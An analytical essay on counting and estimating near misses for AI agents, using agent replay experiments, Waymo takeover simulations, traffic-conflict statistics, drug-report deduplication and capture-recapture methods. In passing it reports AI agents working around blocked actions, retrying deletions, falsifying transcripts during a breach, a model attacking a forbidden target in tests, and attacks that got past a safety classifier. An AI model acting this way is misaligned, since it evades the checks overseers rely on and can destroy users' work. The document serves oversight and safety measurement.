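Canale and Soulis's agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries. The software restores the shop to its exact state before a chosen step and checks that every earlier result comes out the same. It then substitutes a new action, lets the same agent continue alone, and checks whether the task ends correctly, repeating this five times. As a control, which they call a placebo, it replays the agent's original action five times from the same point. The effect of the new action is the difference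 between the two success rates.

Agents are inconsistent, so testing a correction requires a control in which the software replays the original action. When it did this at a randomly chosen step, agents that had previously failed succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, a model proposed correcting a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five runs. With its original action at the same step, it succeeded in three of five runs, so the proposed correction had made the outcome worse.

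The same design could test a near miss, although Canale and Soulis measure completed tasks and not harm. In the branch case, engineers would restore a copy of the repository as it stood just before the block. In one set of runs they would let the deletion go ahead. In the other they would return the denial and let the agent continue. Then

harm prevented = P(harm | action allowed) − P(harm | action blocked).

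Suppose the team loses unmerged work in 18 of 20 runs when the deletion goes ahead, and in 6 of 20 when it is blocked, because the agent finds another way to delete the branches. The block reduced the chance of harm by 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%. If no run in either set loses any work, the block was probably a false alarm, though 20 harmless runs are still compatible with a true rate of loss of up to about 14%.

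A second experiment by Canale and Soulis suggests that replay can identify interventions that prevented nothing. Five models supervised recorded runs and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. On 25 runs that were heading for success, each supervisor intervened between one and eight times. In replays, these interventions changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average.

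The experiment also suggests that a team should not choose a monitor by how well it explains past failures. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points after studying the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when intervening live. It was the only one of the four models tested in both settings that showed a clear gap.

Replay works less well when a failure doesn't repeat. Canale and Soulis started with 143 runs and kept only the 103 that usually ended the same way on replay. When they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts yielded three tasks that it failed repeatedly, and it usually succeeded at those on replay. Near misses by capable agents may often be one-off events. In those cases, replay can estimate how likely harm was, but not what would have happened in that session.

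The method also needs a system that engineers can restore exactly, which is easier for a code repository than for a customer's inbox.

### Failure rates with safeguards switched off

Developers often test models without the safeguards used in the product, to see what the model itself will do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI planted a second, forbidden target beside some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. With safeguards off and reasoning effort at its maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the results describe test conditions, "not normal production use".

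Getting from 55.4% to a deployment rate takes two more factors:

harm rate = P(situation) × P(attempt | situation) × P(safeguards miss | attempt).

Suppose that one task in 10,000 offers a temptation of this kind and that the safeguards miss 10% of attempts. A million tasks would then include about 100 such temptations and produce about 55 attempts, of which the safeguards would stop about 50 and miss five or six. Estimating the number of attempts from the test result requires knowing how often the situation arises.

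Multiplying the factors in this way also assumes that safeguards only filter what the model does, but some of them change its behaviour. OpenAI ran a set of adversarial office tasks with and without its default confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user. Without the policy, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tests and Astra in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Switching from Sol to Astra therefore prevented about 15 failures per 100 tests without the policy but five with it, so testing only without the policy would overstate the benefit of switching under default settings.

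## What road traffic shows about simulated and observed near misses

Road traffic probably offers the best-studied comparison between simulated and real near misses, because engineers can measure both in the same units as crashes. Whether a near miss happens on a street or in a simulator, it has a gap in metres, a closing speed and a time left before impact. Exposure can be measured in miles driven. Even with these measurements, researchers find it hard to estimate crash rates from counts of near misses.

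### Waymo's simulated takeovers

When Waymo tests its self-driving cars with a trained operator at the wheel, the operator can take over at any moment. A takeover resembles a refused permission request, since the log doesn't show whether anything bad would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company simulated what would have happened:

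1. Restart the car's software from its recorded position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover, and let it drive on for a few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted.
4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

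The third step is needed because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind seems to run into it because that vehicle's driver had no reason to brake when the drive was recorded. The driver probably would have braked if the car had actually kept slowing.

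Waymo ran each simulation with the software version that was in the car at the time. Using its newest software would have overstated that software's performance, because engineers had already used these takeovers to improve it.

In 2019 the cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with operators, and by September 2020 they had driven 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, however slight.

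| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or critical injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact, so the 27 that did must have come from at least 27,000 takeovers. The other two simulated contacts were real collisions that would have been worse without the takeover. Counting every takeover as a near miss would have overstated the number of prevented contacts about a thousandfold.

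The actual and simulated contacts also differed in type. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 involved turning or crossing vehicles. An operator can brake for a truck that runs a stop sign, but can presumably do little about a driver approaching too fast from behind. A team with only the collision records would have seen almost no evidence of the danger at junctions, which is a strong argument for using both sources.

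Schwall and colleagues warn that the simulations are not definitive. Their model of other road users gives one response to each situation, so every simulated takeover ends in either a contact or none. Suppose that 5,000 of the takeovers without a simulated contact each carried a 1-in-500 chance of one. That would amount to 10 expected contacts, but the simulated total would include none of them. The simulations could also overstate the risk. For the simulated head-on collision, the engineers assumed that the driver on the wrong side of the road was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues also note that 6.1 million miles are too few to measure the rate of severe crashes. By adding simulated and actual contacts together, they in effect give the simulated ones a discount weight of 1.

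### Did the driverless record bear out the simulations?

By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix without a driver. Waymo reports 0.32 crashes per million driverless miles there in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. The supervised driving in 2019 produced two actual and five simulated crashes of this severity, or about 1.15 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.4. The driverless rate is about a quarter of this combined estimate, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

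This doesn't show that the simulations were wrong. Waymo adds takeovers to a library of scenarios for testing new software, so its engineers may have fixed many of the failures before the cars drove alone. Other drivers may also avoid collisions more often than the model assumed, and the roads and traffic have changed since 2019. The two actual crashes alone would have given a rate of 0.33 per million miles, which is almost exactly right. But two crashes are consistent with any rate from 0.04 to 1.2, so the match is probably luck.

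The types of crash allow a slightly finer comparison, although the categories in the two publications don't correspond exactly.

| Airbag crashes | Simulated, 2019 | Actual, 2019–20 | Driverless, to March 2026 | Human benchmark for the same driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or crossing vehicles | 4 | 1 | 11 | 206 |
| Rear-end | 0 | 2 | 28 | 48 |
| Head-on | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
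| Other | 0 | 0 | 19 | 52 |

The driverless record supports the early finding of no single-vehicle crashes. That finding was weak evidence in 2020, since at the benchmark rate human drivers would have had only about one such airbag crash in 6.1 million miles. Turning and crossing vehicles at junctions accounted for a much smaller share of airbag crashes in the driverless record (11 of 66) than in the early data (five of eight). We would expect this drop if engineers concentrated on the dangers that the takeovers exposed, but also if the simulations had exaggerated those dangers.

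To tell these explanations apart, Waymo would have to simulate takeovers and count driverless crashes for the same software, on the same roads, in the same period. Neither publication does this. OpenAI came closer with deployment simulation, comparing forecasts for a model with that model's record after release.

The later figures are also Waymo's own, although American operators must report such crashes to the federal regulator and Waymo lists the reports it used. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly checks these figures by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that filed reports on driverless cars. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's for junction and single-vehicle crashes. The comparison doesn't need mileage, which many operators don't publish, but without mileage it cannot give crash rates.

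The crash rate in supervised testing can be too high or too low as a forecast for driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per mile in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than supervised test cars from the industry as a whole, and Cruise's crashed much more often. Both companies had driven only about a million driverless miles or less.

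### Time-to-collision

Waymo's method starts from takeovers, but researchers can also find near misses in ordinary traffic by measuring how close vehicles come to hitting each other. The most common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. For one vehicle following another,

time-to-collision = gap ÷ (speed of the follower − speed of the leader).

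If a car travels at 20 metres per second and the car 16 metres ahead travels at 12, the gap closes at 8 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 16 ÷ 8 = 2 seconds. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis Using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (Azevedo, Cardoso and Ben-Akiva, 2018) also uses the braking needed to avoid the crash, which is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. In this example it is 64 ÷ 32 = 2 metres per second squared.

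Now suppose two cars in a slow queue are 4 metres apart and closing at 2 metres per second. The time-to-collision is again 2 seconds, but the driver needs only a quarter of the braking. A crash would also release about one sixteenth of the energy, assuming cars of equal weight. Time-to-collision measures closeness in time, so severity still needs a separate measure.

Researchers don't agree on how short the time must be to count as dangerous. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, labels a simulated encounter a near-crash if a version of this measure falls to half a second or less, and risk-free if it stays above two seconds. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, consider anything from 1 to 2.5 seconds ambiguous and point out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

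### Closeness without the final error

Many of those encounters end safely because the driver is paying attention. Astarita and Giofré (2019) object in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* that measures of closeness omit what turns a near miss into a crash, often a further error such as a glance at a phone. A driver who follows closely but watches the road may be safer than one who keeps a longer gap and looks away.

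Astarita and Giofré quote an example from Tarko and colleagues in which hard braking can be a misleading warning sign. Some drivers brake hard to avoid a crash, while others crash because they fail to brake, so a count of hard braking would include the first group and miss the second.

Measures of closeness can also miss danger altogether. Two cars passing in opposite directions may be only a metre or two apart, and a brief swerve by either driver would cause a head-on crash, yet time-to-collision doesn't capture this danger because their paths don't cross. The same applies to a car driving alongside a barrier.

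They instead add the error to the simulation. They pick a driver, assume the driver stops reacting and holds the same speed for a set time, and check whether the car hits anything. They then add up the energy of all the resulting crashes to measure risk. They report that preliminary results agree well with crash statistics. The method still needs an assumption about how often and for how long drivers lapse, so it doesn't produce a crash rate by itself.

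### Do traffic conflicts predict crash counts?

Traffic engineers call these close encounters conflicts. The usual way to test them is to count conflicts at several sites and compare the counts with crash records. According to Azevedo and colleagues, this approach has traditionally assumed that expected crashes are proportional to conflicts:

expected crashes = k × conflicts,

where k is the chance that a conflict becomes a crash. Suppose one junction has 40,000 conflicts a year and another has 20,000. If k is 1 in 20,000 at both, we would expect two crashes a year at the first and one at the second. But if poor lighting raises k to 1 in 5,000 at the second junction, we would expect four crashes there, and the conflict counts would rank the junctions the wrong way round.

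Astarita and Giofré list eight studies from 2010 to 2015 that compared real crash data with measured or simulated conflicts, and describe the results as acceptable. Li and colleagues are more sceptical, finding that the correlation between conflicts and crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that conflict measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but not for estimating absolute risk. That seems the safer reading, because busy junctions have more of both conflicts and crashes, and even a good correlation across junctions may only reflect traffic volume.

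A weak correlation with crash records is not decisive either. A junction that averages two crashes a year will, by chance, have none in about one year in seven and four or more in about one year in seven, so even a perfect measure of crash risk would match a single year's records poorly. The records are also incomplete. Li and colleagues put underreporting of minor and non-injury crashes at 30% to 40%.

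Most traffic simulators were designed to keep vehicles from colliding, so when the standard analysis software finds a "crash" in a simulator's output, Astarita and Giofré attribute it to a graphical inaccuracy. Li and colleagues add that simulators usually vary hazards independently. If slippery roads, poor visibility and late braking each occurred 1% of the time, a simulator that varied them independently would combine all three in one case in a million. But if rain caused both the slippery roads and the poor visibility, all three would really occur together in closer to one case in 10,000.

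Azevedo and colleagues replace the fixed ratio with separate formulas for rear-end, lane-changing and run-off-road crashes on an urban motorway, based on details such as required braking and the gaps between lanes. Separate formulas make sense because a car can leave the road without coming near another vehicle. They calibrated the simulator to real trajectories but estimated and validated the model with simulated data, so its performance depends on how realistic the simulated driving is.

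### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value methods try to estimate crash rates from near misses alone. Azevedo and colleagues cite Songchitruksa and Tarko, who studied right-angle crashes at urban junctions using post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. An interval of zero or less means a crash. Researchers select the closest encounters, fit a curve showing how quickly they become rarer as the interval shrinks, and extend the curve to zero.

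One common version considers only encounters below a threshold *u*. The chance that such an encounter becomes a crash is

P(crash | interval below *u*) = (1 + ξ*u* ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the typical distance below the threshold and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*u*/σ). The main assumption is that the curve fitted to the near misses continues in the same way down to a crash.

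A small change in the shape parameter makes a very large difference. The values in the table are invented, with a threshold of 1 second and a σ of 0.1 seconds.

| Tail shape ξ | Encounters below 0.7 seconds, out of 300 | Predicted crashes per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | About 12 | 0.1 |
| 0 | About 15 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | About 18 | 30 |

A study that observed 300 close encounters could not reliably distinguish 12 from 18, yet the predicted crash rates differ by a factor of about 300. Li and colleagues describe the assumptions about the tail as strong and hard to verify. More data would narrow the range but would not resolve Astarita and Giofré's objection. If crashes mostly happen when someone has stopped looking, near misses among attentive drivers may follow a different curve.

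### What carries over to software agents

Waymo reports simulated and actual contacts separately and breaks both down by type and severity. This layout is the most useful thing to copy from Waymo. An AI company could publish its results in the same way, listing blocked actions that replay suggests would have done harm beside actions that did harm.

Engineers who replay a blocked command can also take the same two precautions as Waymo. They should use the model and safeguard versions from the time of the block, because later versions may have been changed in response to it. They should also include the reactions of other people and systems. In the branch example, a colleague might notice the deletion within a minute and restore the work from a local copy. A replay that left out the colleague's reaction would count the work as lost.

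An AI agent's reactions to being blocked will be much harder to model than a driver's reactions. Waymo simulates a few seconds after a takeover, and braking and steering limit what people can do in that time. An agent may continue for hours after a block and look for another way to get the same result.

Time-to-collision has no obvious equivalent for AI agents. An agent that is one command away from deleting a database may never issue the command, while another may reach the same point through a single mistyped path. Counting the safeguards left between an action and harm is a possible substitute, but safeguards vary in strength and are not independent. Anthropic's testers and classifier tended to miss the same commands, so a human check behind the classifier would have added very little protection.

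Without such a measure, extreme value methods don't transfer to agents either, because these methods need a continuous quantity that reaches a known value exactly when harm occurs. A monitor's risk score is continuous, but harmless actions can score high and harmful ones can score low.

Severity is an easier problem to solve. Waymo can use a standard scale because crash databases link changes in speed to injuries. The severity weights that Rabanser and colleagues give to an agent's violations are not based on observed harm in the same way. A company could record hours of lost work, the number of people whose data leaked or the cost of recovery, but it would still have to decide how to compare a leaked password with a deleted branch.

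Outsiders could adapt the approach of *Where ADS Crashes Differ* when companies don't publish how many actions their agents take. If deletions fell from half of all reported incidents to a fifth after a new safeguard, that would be some evidence that the safeguard worked. It would be much weaker than the evidence from crash data, because few companies have to report what their agents do, and a company might have stopped reporting deletions.

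## How the same event gets counted more than once

In Anthropic's study, testers refused 143 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 937. Adding these gives 1,080, which is more than the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, because 137 commands were both refused and blocked. Counting each command once gives 943, which is below the true total because neither the testers nor the classifier caught the other 110.

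A team that combines near-miss records can overcount or undercount events, and it usually won't know the true number. It can remove duplicates by matching records, but some records that aren't duplicates still rest on the same evidence.

### Five forms of double counting

| What happens | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources record one event | The branch deletion leaves an alert, a refusal and a ticket | The count is too high |
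| An agent retries after a block | The classifier blocks three versions of the same delete command | The count is too high |
| Engineers replay one incident many times | 50 runs start from one recorded session | One situation looks like 50 |
| One model grades every source | The same model labels the alert, the ticket and the replay | One judgement looks like three |
| A monitor learns from past records | A classifier tuned on refusals flags similar actions | Old evidence looks like new agreement |

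Retries can badly distort a count because one agent can log up to 20 blocks before Claude Code returns to manual approval. If 90 sessions have one block each and 10 sessions have 20 each, those 10 sessions account for 200 of the 290 blocks. Counting sessions with at least one block is one way to avoid this. Anthropic reports such a figure for the company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. But this method would count two unrelated near misses in a long session as one.

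Under a proposed rule, blocked actions count as one episode when the agent seeks the same result on the same target in the same session. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors in use for training. Counting pods would give about 2,000 near misses, and counting commands would give at least two. The case should be recorded as one episode, with its scale entered in the severity field.

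The number of attempts is still worth keeping, because each retry gives the safeguard another chance to fail. If a classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tried three times would get at least one action past it 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that blocks one version of a command will usually block a similar one.

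### Matching by identifier, then by resemblance

A shared identifier is the best starting point for a match. *A Standardized Dataset of a Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System* removes duplicates from a US collection of drug side effect reports, first by keeping only the latest report for each case identifier. It then compares specific fields to find reports that describe the same case under different identifiers. Common values are weak evidence of a match because many unrelated reports share them. For example, about 65% of the reports come from the United States and about 54% concern women.

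Two records can share a session identifier and still describe different episodes. A Dutch study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011), shows the same problem with records matched by patient. It started from a review of 5,375 patient records at 14 hospitals, which had found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care. The researchers looked for each event in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. For 70 of the events, the patient appeared in at least one report. When the researchers compared dates and descriptions, only 18 of the 70 had a report about the same or a related event, so matching on the patient alone would have nearly quadrupled the number of matches.

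A London hospital had similar trouble. In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) initially linked 909 complaints to staff reports apparently about the same patient. They rejected 363 because the two accounts described different events and 107 because the patients were different, for example two people with the same name. After other exclusions, 402 remained. People could reliably tell whether two accounts described the same event after reading both. In a sample of 41 matched events, two reviewers disagreed about only one.

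When records share no identifier, a team can use probabilistic linkage, a method that Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969. It compares each field in a pair of records and asks how much more likely agreement is if both describe the same event:

odds of a match = prior odds × (m₁ ÷ u₁) × (m₂ ÷ u₂) × …

Here m is the chance that a field agrees when two records describe the same event, and u is the chance that it agrees when they don't. If a field disagrees, its factor is (1 − m) ÷ (1 − u). If a field is missing, the team leaves it out.

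Suppose a team compares 1,000 alerts with 200 tickets, and 100 of the 200,000 possible pairs describe the same event. The prior odds that a given pair matches are about 1 to 2,000. These and the other values are invented.

| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, within two minutes | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.10 |
| Type of action | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |
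| Target | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.20 |

If the time, action and target all agree, the probability of a match is over 99%. If only the target differs, it is 63%, and a person should look at the pair. If only the time differs, it is 7%. If the monitor exported the time but not the action or target, as Cowork does by default, perfect agreement on time would give a probability of only 31%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu warn in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) that this assumption can bias the result. The assumption would fail during a nightly clean-up if dozens of agents deleted branches from the same repository within minutes, because unrelated records would then agree on time, action and target.

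*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of duplicate detection in the World Health Organization's database of drug reports. The existing software used worldwide frequencies to judge how unusual it was for two reports to share a detail. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs as duplicates. A doctor checked 15 of them and found no real duplicates. Removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 30% of the country's reports. A new version, which uses each country's own frequencies among other changes, flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 that the doctor checked were real duplicates. A company should likewise estimate u, the probability that two unrelated records share a detail, separately for each team or repository.

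Matching records pair by pair across more than two sources can produce contradictions. For example, a refusal may match an alert and the alert may match a ticket, but the ticket may not match the refusal. *A Generalized Fellegi–Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (Sadinle and Fienberg, 2012) avoids this by estimating the probability of each possible grouping as a whole. Three records can be grouped in five ways and four records in 15, so the computation grows quickly. For AI agents, a simpler option would be to match every record to an entry in the agent's action log instead of to the other records.

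### What wrong matches cost

A missed match leaves a duplicate in the count. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) examined 2,297 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration and found that 901 of them fell into 237 sets of duplicates. The reports described only 1,633 separate cases, so the raw count was 41% too high. The sample probably had a higher share of duplicates than the whole database. The share also ranged from none to 94% across the 12 drug reviews the sample came from, so dividing every count by the same factor wouldn't correct the counts.

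Only 39 of the 237 sets agreed on all seven fields that Janiczak and colleagues compared, so a rule requiring exact agreement would leave most of these duplicates in place.

Duplication also tends to inflate the count of severe and well-known cases. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a duplication rate for the WHO's database of 2.5% overall, but 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published literature. Public catalogues of AI failures probably have the same problem. Anyone who pooled the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* with the 62 failures in *The CASE Framework* would have to check for shared cases, since both draw on public reports.

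A false match causes the opposite error by removing a real event from the count. If two agents delete branches from the same repository on the same afternoon, merging the records hides that the failure happened twice, which may be the most important information they contain.

Comparing the wording of reports helps find duplicates, but it isn't accurate enough to merge reports automatically. Janiczak and colleagues tested a language model's measure of similarity. One cut-off caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of other pairs. When they compared only reports from the same drug review, a cut-off that caught 92% of duplicates wrongly flagged 30% of other pairs. In the example with 200,000 pairs, even a 6% error rate would produce about 12,000 false matches for 100 real ones. A better use of similarity would be to decide which pairs a person reads first.

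Merging correctly matched reports can still lose information if the merged record keeps only one account. In London, patients described 78 of the shared events as causing major harm or death, but staff had recorded 69% of those as near misses or as causing no harm or low harm. Van Dael and colleagues did not determine who was right in each case. A merged record should keep both severity ratings, because otherwise the choice of source would decide whether an event counts as a near miss or an incident.

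### How much hospital sources overlap

Hospital reporting systems overlap so little that combining them produces few duplicates. Of the 18 adverse events that Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues found in any reporting system, staff alone had reported nine, patients alone eight, and both groups one. Adding the staff and patient lists would count one event twice, giving 19 instead of 18. None of the systems contained the other 480 adverse events, which is a much bigger problem. In London, the 446 shared events appeared in 7.6% of complaints and 0.6% of staff reports.

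*Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety* (2010) also reports little overlap between incident reports, patient complaints, risk management, malpractice claims and rounds by executives. Doctors made 50% of the risk management reports but only 2.5% of the incident reports. However, the study sorted reports into 23 categories and seems to have judged overlap by category, not by matching individual events. The study ran for 22 months at Brigham and Women's Hospital, according to a CRICO summary (2010), but the malpractice claims covered 1996 to 2006, so many of them could not have matched anything in the other systems. The study is good evidence that the systems find different kinds of problem, but it can't show how often one event was counted twice.

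Sources that record AI agents automatically will probably overlap much more than hospital reports do, because a monitor can check every command that reaches it without anyone having to decide to write a report. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked 96% of the commands that the testers refused. Tickets do depend on someone deciding to write them, so they may overlap with alerts about as poorly as complaints overlap with staff reports.

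### Protecting reporters and removing duplicates

Records of the same event are hard to match when they are anonymous. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012) collected 736 incident reports and 235 complaints from 2007, plus 44 cases from a review of deaths in 2008. Patients and staff were anonymous, so the researchers could not tell which records described the same event and could only compare the mix of problems in each source. Assuming one event per record and no overlap between the two years, the number of separate events could be between 780 and 1,015.

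Anonymity also affected the Dutch comparison. Seven of the 21 invited hospitals declined, and an anonymous reporting system was among the reasons. The researchers also excluded 1,236 of 10,668 reports because they were anonymous, named no specific patient or concerned the previous year.

The case for anonymous reporting is strong because staff who expect blame may not report at all. If an engineer reports approving a destructive command, a session identifier in the report would reveal who they are to anyone with access to the logs. Removing the identifier protects the engineer but makes it difficult to match the report with the alert for the same event.

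The Dutch researchers matched patients by identifying details, then sent a questionnaire to the officer who held each of the 422 matching reports. This let the officers describe the events without handing over the confidential files, and they returned all 422 questionnaires.

An AI company could adapt this by having someone outside the reporter's management match records before removing names and session identifiers. Only a new episode label would go into the shared database. Matching early is useful because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, national regulators hold more detail than they pass on to the WHO, and the shared version of some confirmed duplicates contains too little information for even a human reader to recognise them.

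Removing names may not be enough in a small team, where the time and target of a command could identify the person. The shared record might then need to give only the month and the type of action. Some people will still report only if nobody can trace them, and turning their reports away would be a mistake. If these reports can't be matched to other records, the company can publish a range. With 40 matched episodes and 10 anonymous reports, the total is between 40, if every anonymous report repeats a matched episode, and 50, if each describes a different new event.

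### Estimating what every source missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many events no source recorded. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For Anthropic's study, the reasoning is that the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, so it probably blocked the same share of all dangerous commands. It blocked 937 in total, which gives

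143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978.

Subtracting the 943 commands that appear on at least one list leaves an estimated 35 that neither caught. The true number was 110.

| Method | Estimated dangerous commands | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the lists | 943 | 0 |
| Capture-recapture, assuming independence | 978 | 35 |
| Nour's formula for dependent lists | 999 | 56 |
| Actual number | 1,053 | 110 |

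The estimate is too low because commands missed by one safeguard tended to be missed by the other. The strength of this tendency is the odds ratio,

(137 × 110) ÷ (6 × 800) ≈ 3.1,

which would be 1 if the two were independent. Because only six commands were refused by testers and allowed by the classifier, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.4 to 7.3. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that lists in public health and demography often depend on each other in the same direction, which also leads to underestimates.

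Tester fatigue is an unlikely cause, since the classifier's block rate did not change as sessions got longer. Some commands probably looked less dangerous to both the testers and the classifier. Suppose there are 500 obvious dangers and 500 subtle ones, and two reviewers each catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 500 in total, and 340 appear on both lists. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 500 × 500 ÷ 340 = 735 instead of 1,000, even though the reviewers never influence each other. Estimating the two kinds separately gives the correct total of 500 for each.

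A real team wouldn't know which dangers are subtle, and it couldn't tell from two lists alone whether they are dependent. In *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system*, Chatterjee and Mukherjee (2018) explain that the lists supply three counts but the model has four unknowns: the total, the first source's catch rate, and the second source's catch rates for events that the first caught and for those it missed. The team therefore has to make an assumption. Chatterjee and Mukherjee also describe Nour's formula, which assumes that an event on one list is more likely to be on the other. The formula improves the estimate for Anthropic's study but accounts for only about half of the missing commands.

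According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), statisticians mainly use two remedies. One is to measure the characteristics that make events easy or hard to catch and assume the lists are independent for similar events, as in the example with obvious and subtle dangers. The other is to add more lists and model the dependence between them, assuming that the most complex interaction is absent. Either remedy fails if the remaining dependence violates its assumption.

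Reporting a range is more honest. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to calculate one from limits on the dependence. In Anthropic's study, the number of commands missed by both safeguards is about 35 times the odds ratio. If a team knew only that the odds ratio was between 1 and 5, it would estimate that 35 to 175 commands had escaped both. A seeded test could be used to estimate the odds ratio, but only if the planted dangers resemble the real ones.

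Matching errors also affect the estimate. Dasylva and colleagues explain that missed matches make sources look less complete than they are, while false matches make them look more complete. If Anthropic had failed to match 10 of the 137 shared commands, the estimate would have been 143 × 937 ÷ 127 = 1,055, which is almost exactly right, but only because the missed matches happened to cancel the effect of dependence.

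The method also requires lists without false alarms, so people would first have to review both the refusals and the alerts in ordinary logs. Both safeguards must have a chance to catch the same action, but Claude Code normally sends an action either to the user or to the classifier. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. A company could create overlap by running the classifier silently on sessions where people approve the actions.

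The Dutch hospital data show how unreliable a capture-recapture estimate is when overlap is small. Staff reported 10 of the adverse events and patients reported nine, with one in common, so the estimate would be 10 × 9 ÷ 1 = 90, but the record review had found 498. One more shared event would have halved the estimate to 45. The method also can't count events that neither group would ever report. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues note that doctors often don't regard complications as reportable and discuss them in separate meetings. Agent sessions that run with neither approval prompts nor a monitor leave the same kind of gap.

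### Lineage and evidence that only looks independent

Two records in different systems can come from the same observation. In London, a patient's concern had prompted 123 of the 446 staff reports that matched a complaint. Those staff reports may add useful detail, but they don't show that staff noticed the problem on their own. Similarly, a ticket that someone writes because an alert fired is not a second detection, so the ticket should record what prompted it.

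Replays should also be linked to the original event so that they aren't counted as new ones. Suppose a database contains four real branch deletions. Engineers replay one of them 50 times, and the deletion recurs in 15 of the replays. A simple search would find 19 deletions, 16 of which trace back to a single session. If the database also recorded lineage, meaning which data were used to produce other data, the same search would find four episodes and an estimate that one of them recurs in 30% of replays.

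A replay also reproduces any errors in the original record. If an agent falsified the transcript, as some did during the Hugging Face breach, 50 replays would all start from the same false record.

Drug regulators already have a form of lineage, since their standard report format includes a field for the identifier a case had in an earlier transmission. Barrett and colleagues found in a preliminary check that 76% of the links made this way were correct. Some identifiers were plain numbers that could match by coincidence, so they accepted only those that began with a recognisable prefix, such as a country code. They could link only about 65,000 pairs in a database of tens of millions of reports. A lineage field is therefore useful only if the identifiers are unique and people, or preferably software, fill it in.

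For AI agents, a proposed lineage record would identify the original episode, show whether the new item is an exact replay or an altered scenario, and list the changes. It should also list every monitor that developers trained or tuned on the item, because a monitor may appear to confirm old evidence that it has only learned to repeat. For example, a classifier tuned on past refusals will flag more actions of the kind that people refuse. It would then agree with people more often, but that agreement would provide little information about dangers that both overlook.

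Anthropic's work with Apollo Research shows how to test for this. Apollo shared attacks that had got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then retested the classifier on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic also reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks it used to strengthen the classifier. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be about 8%.

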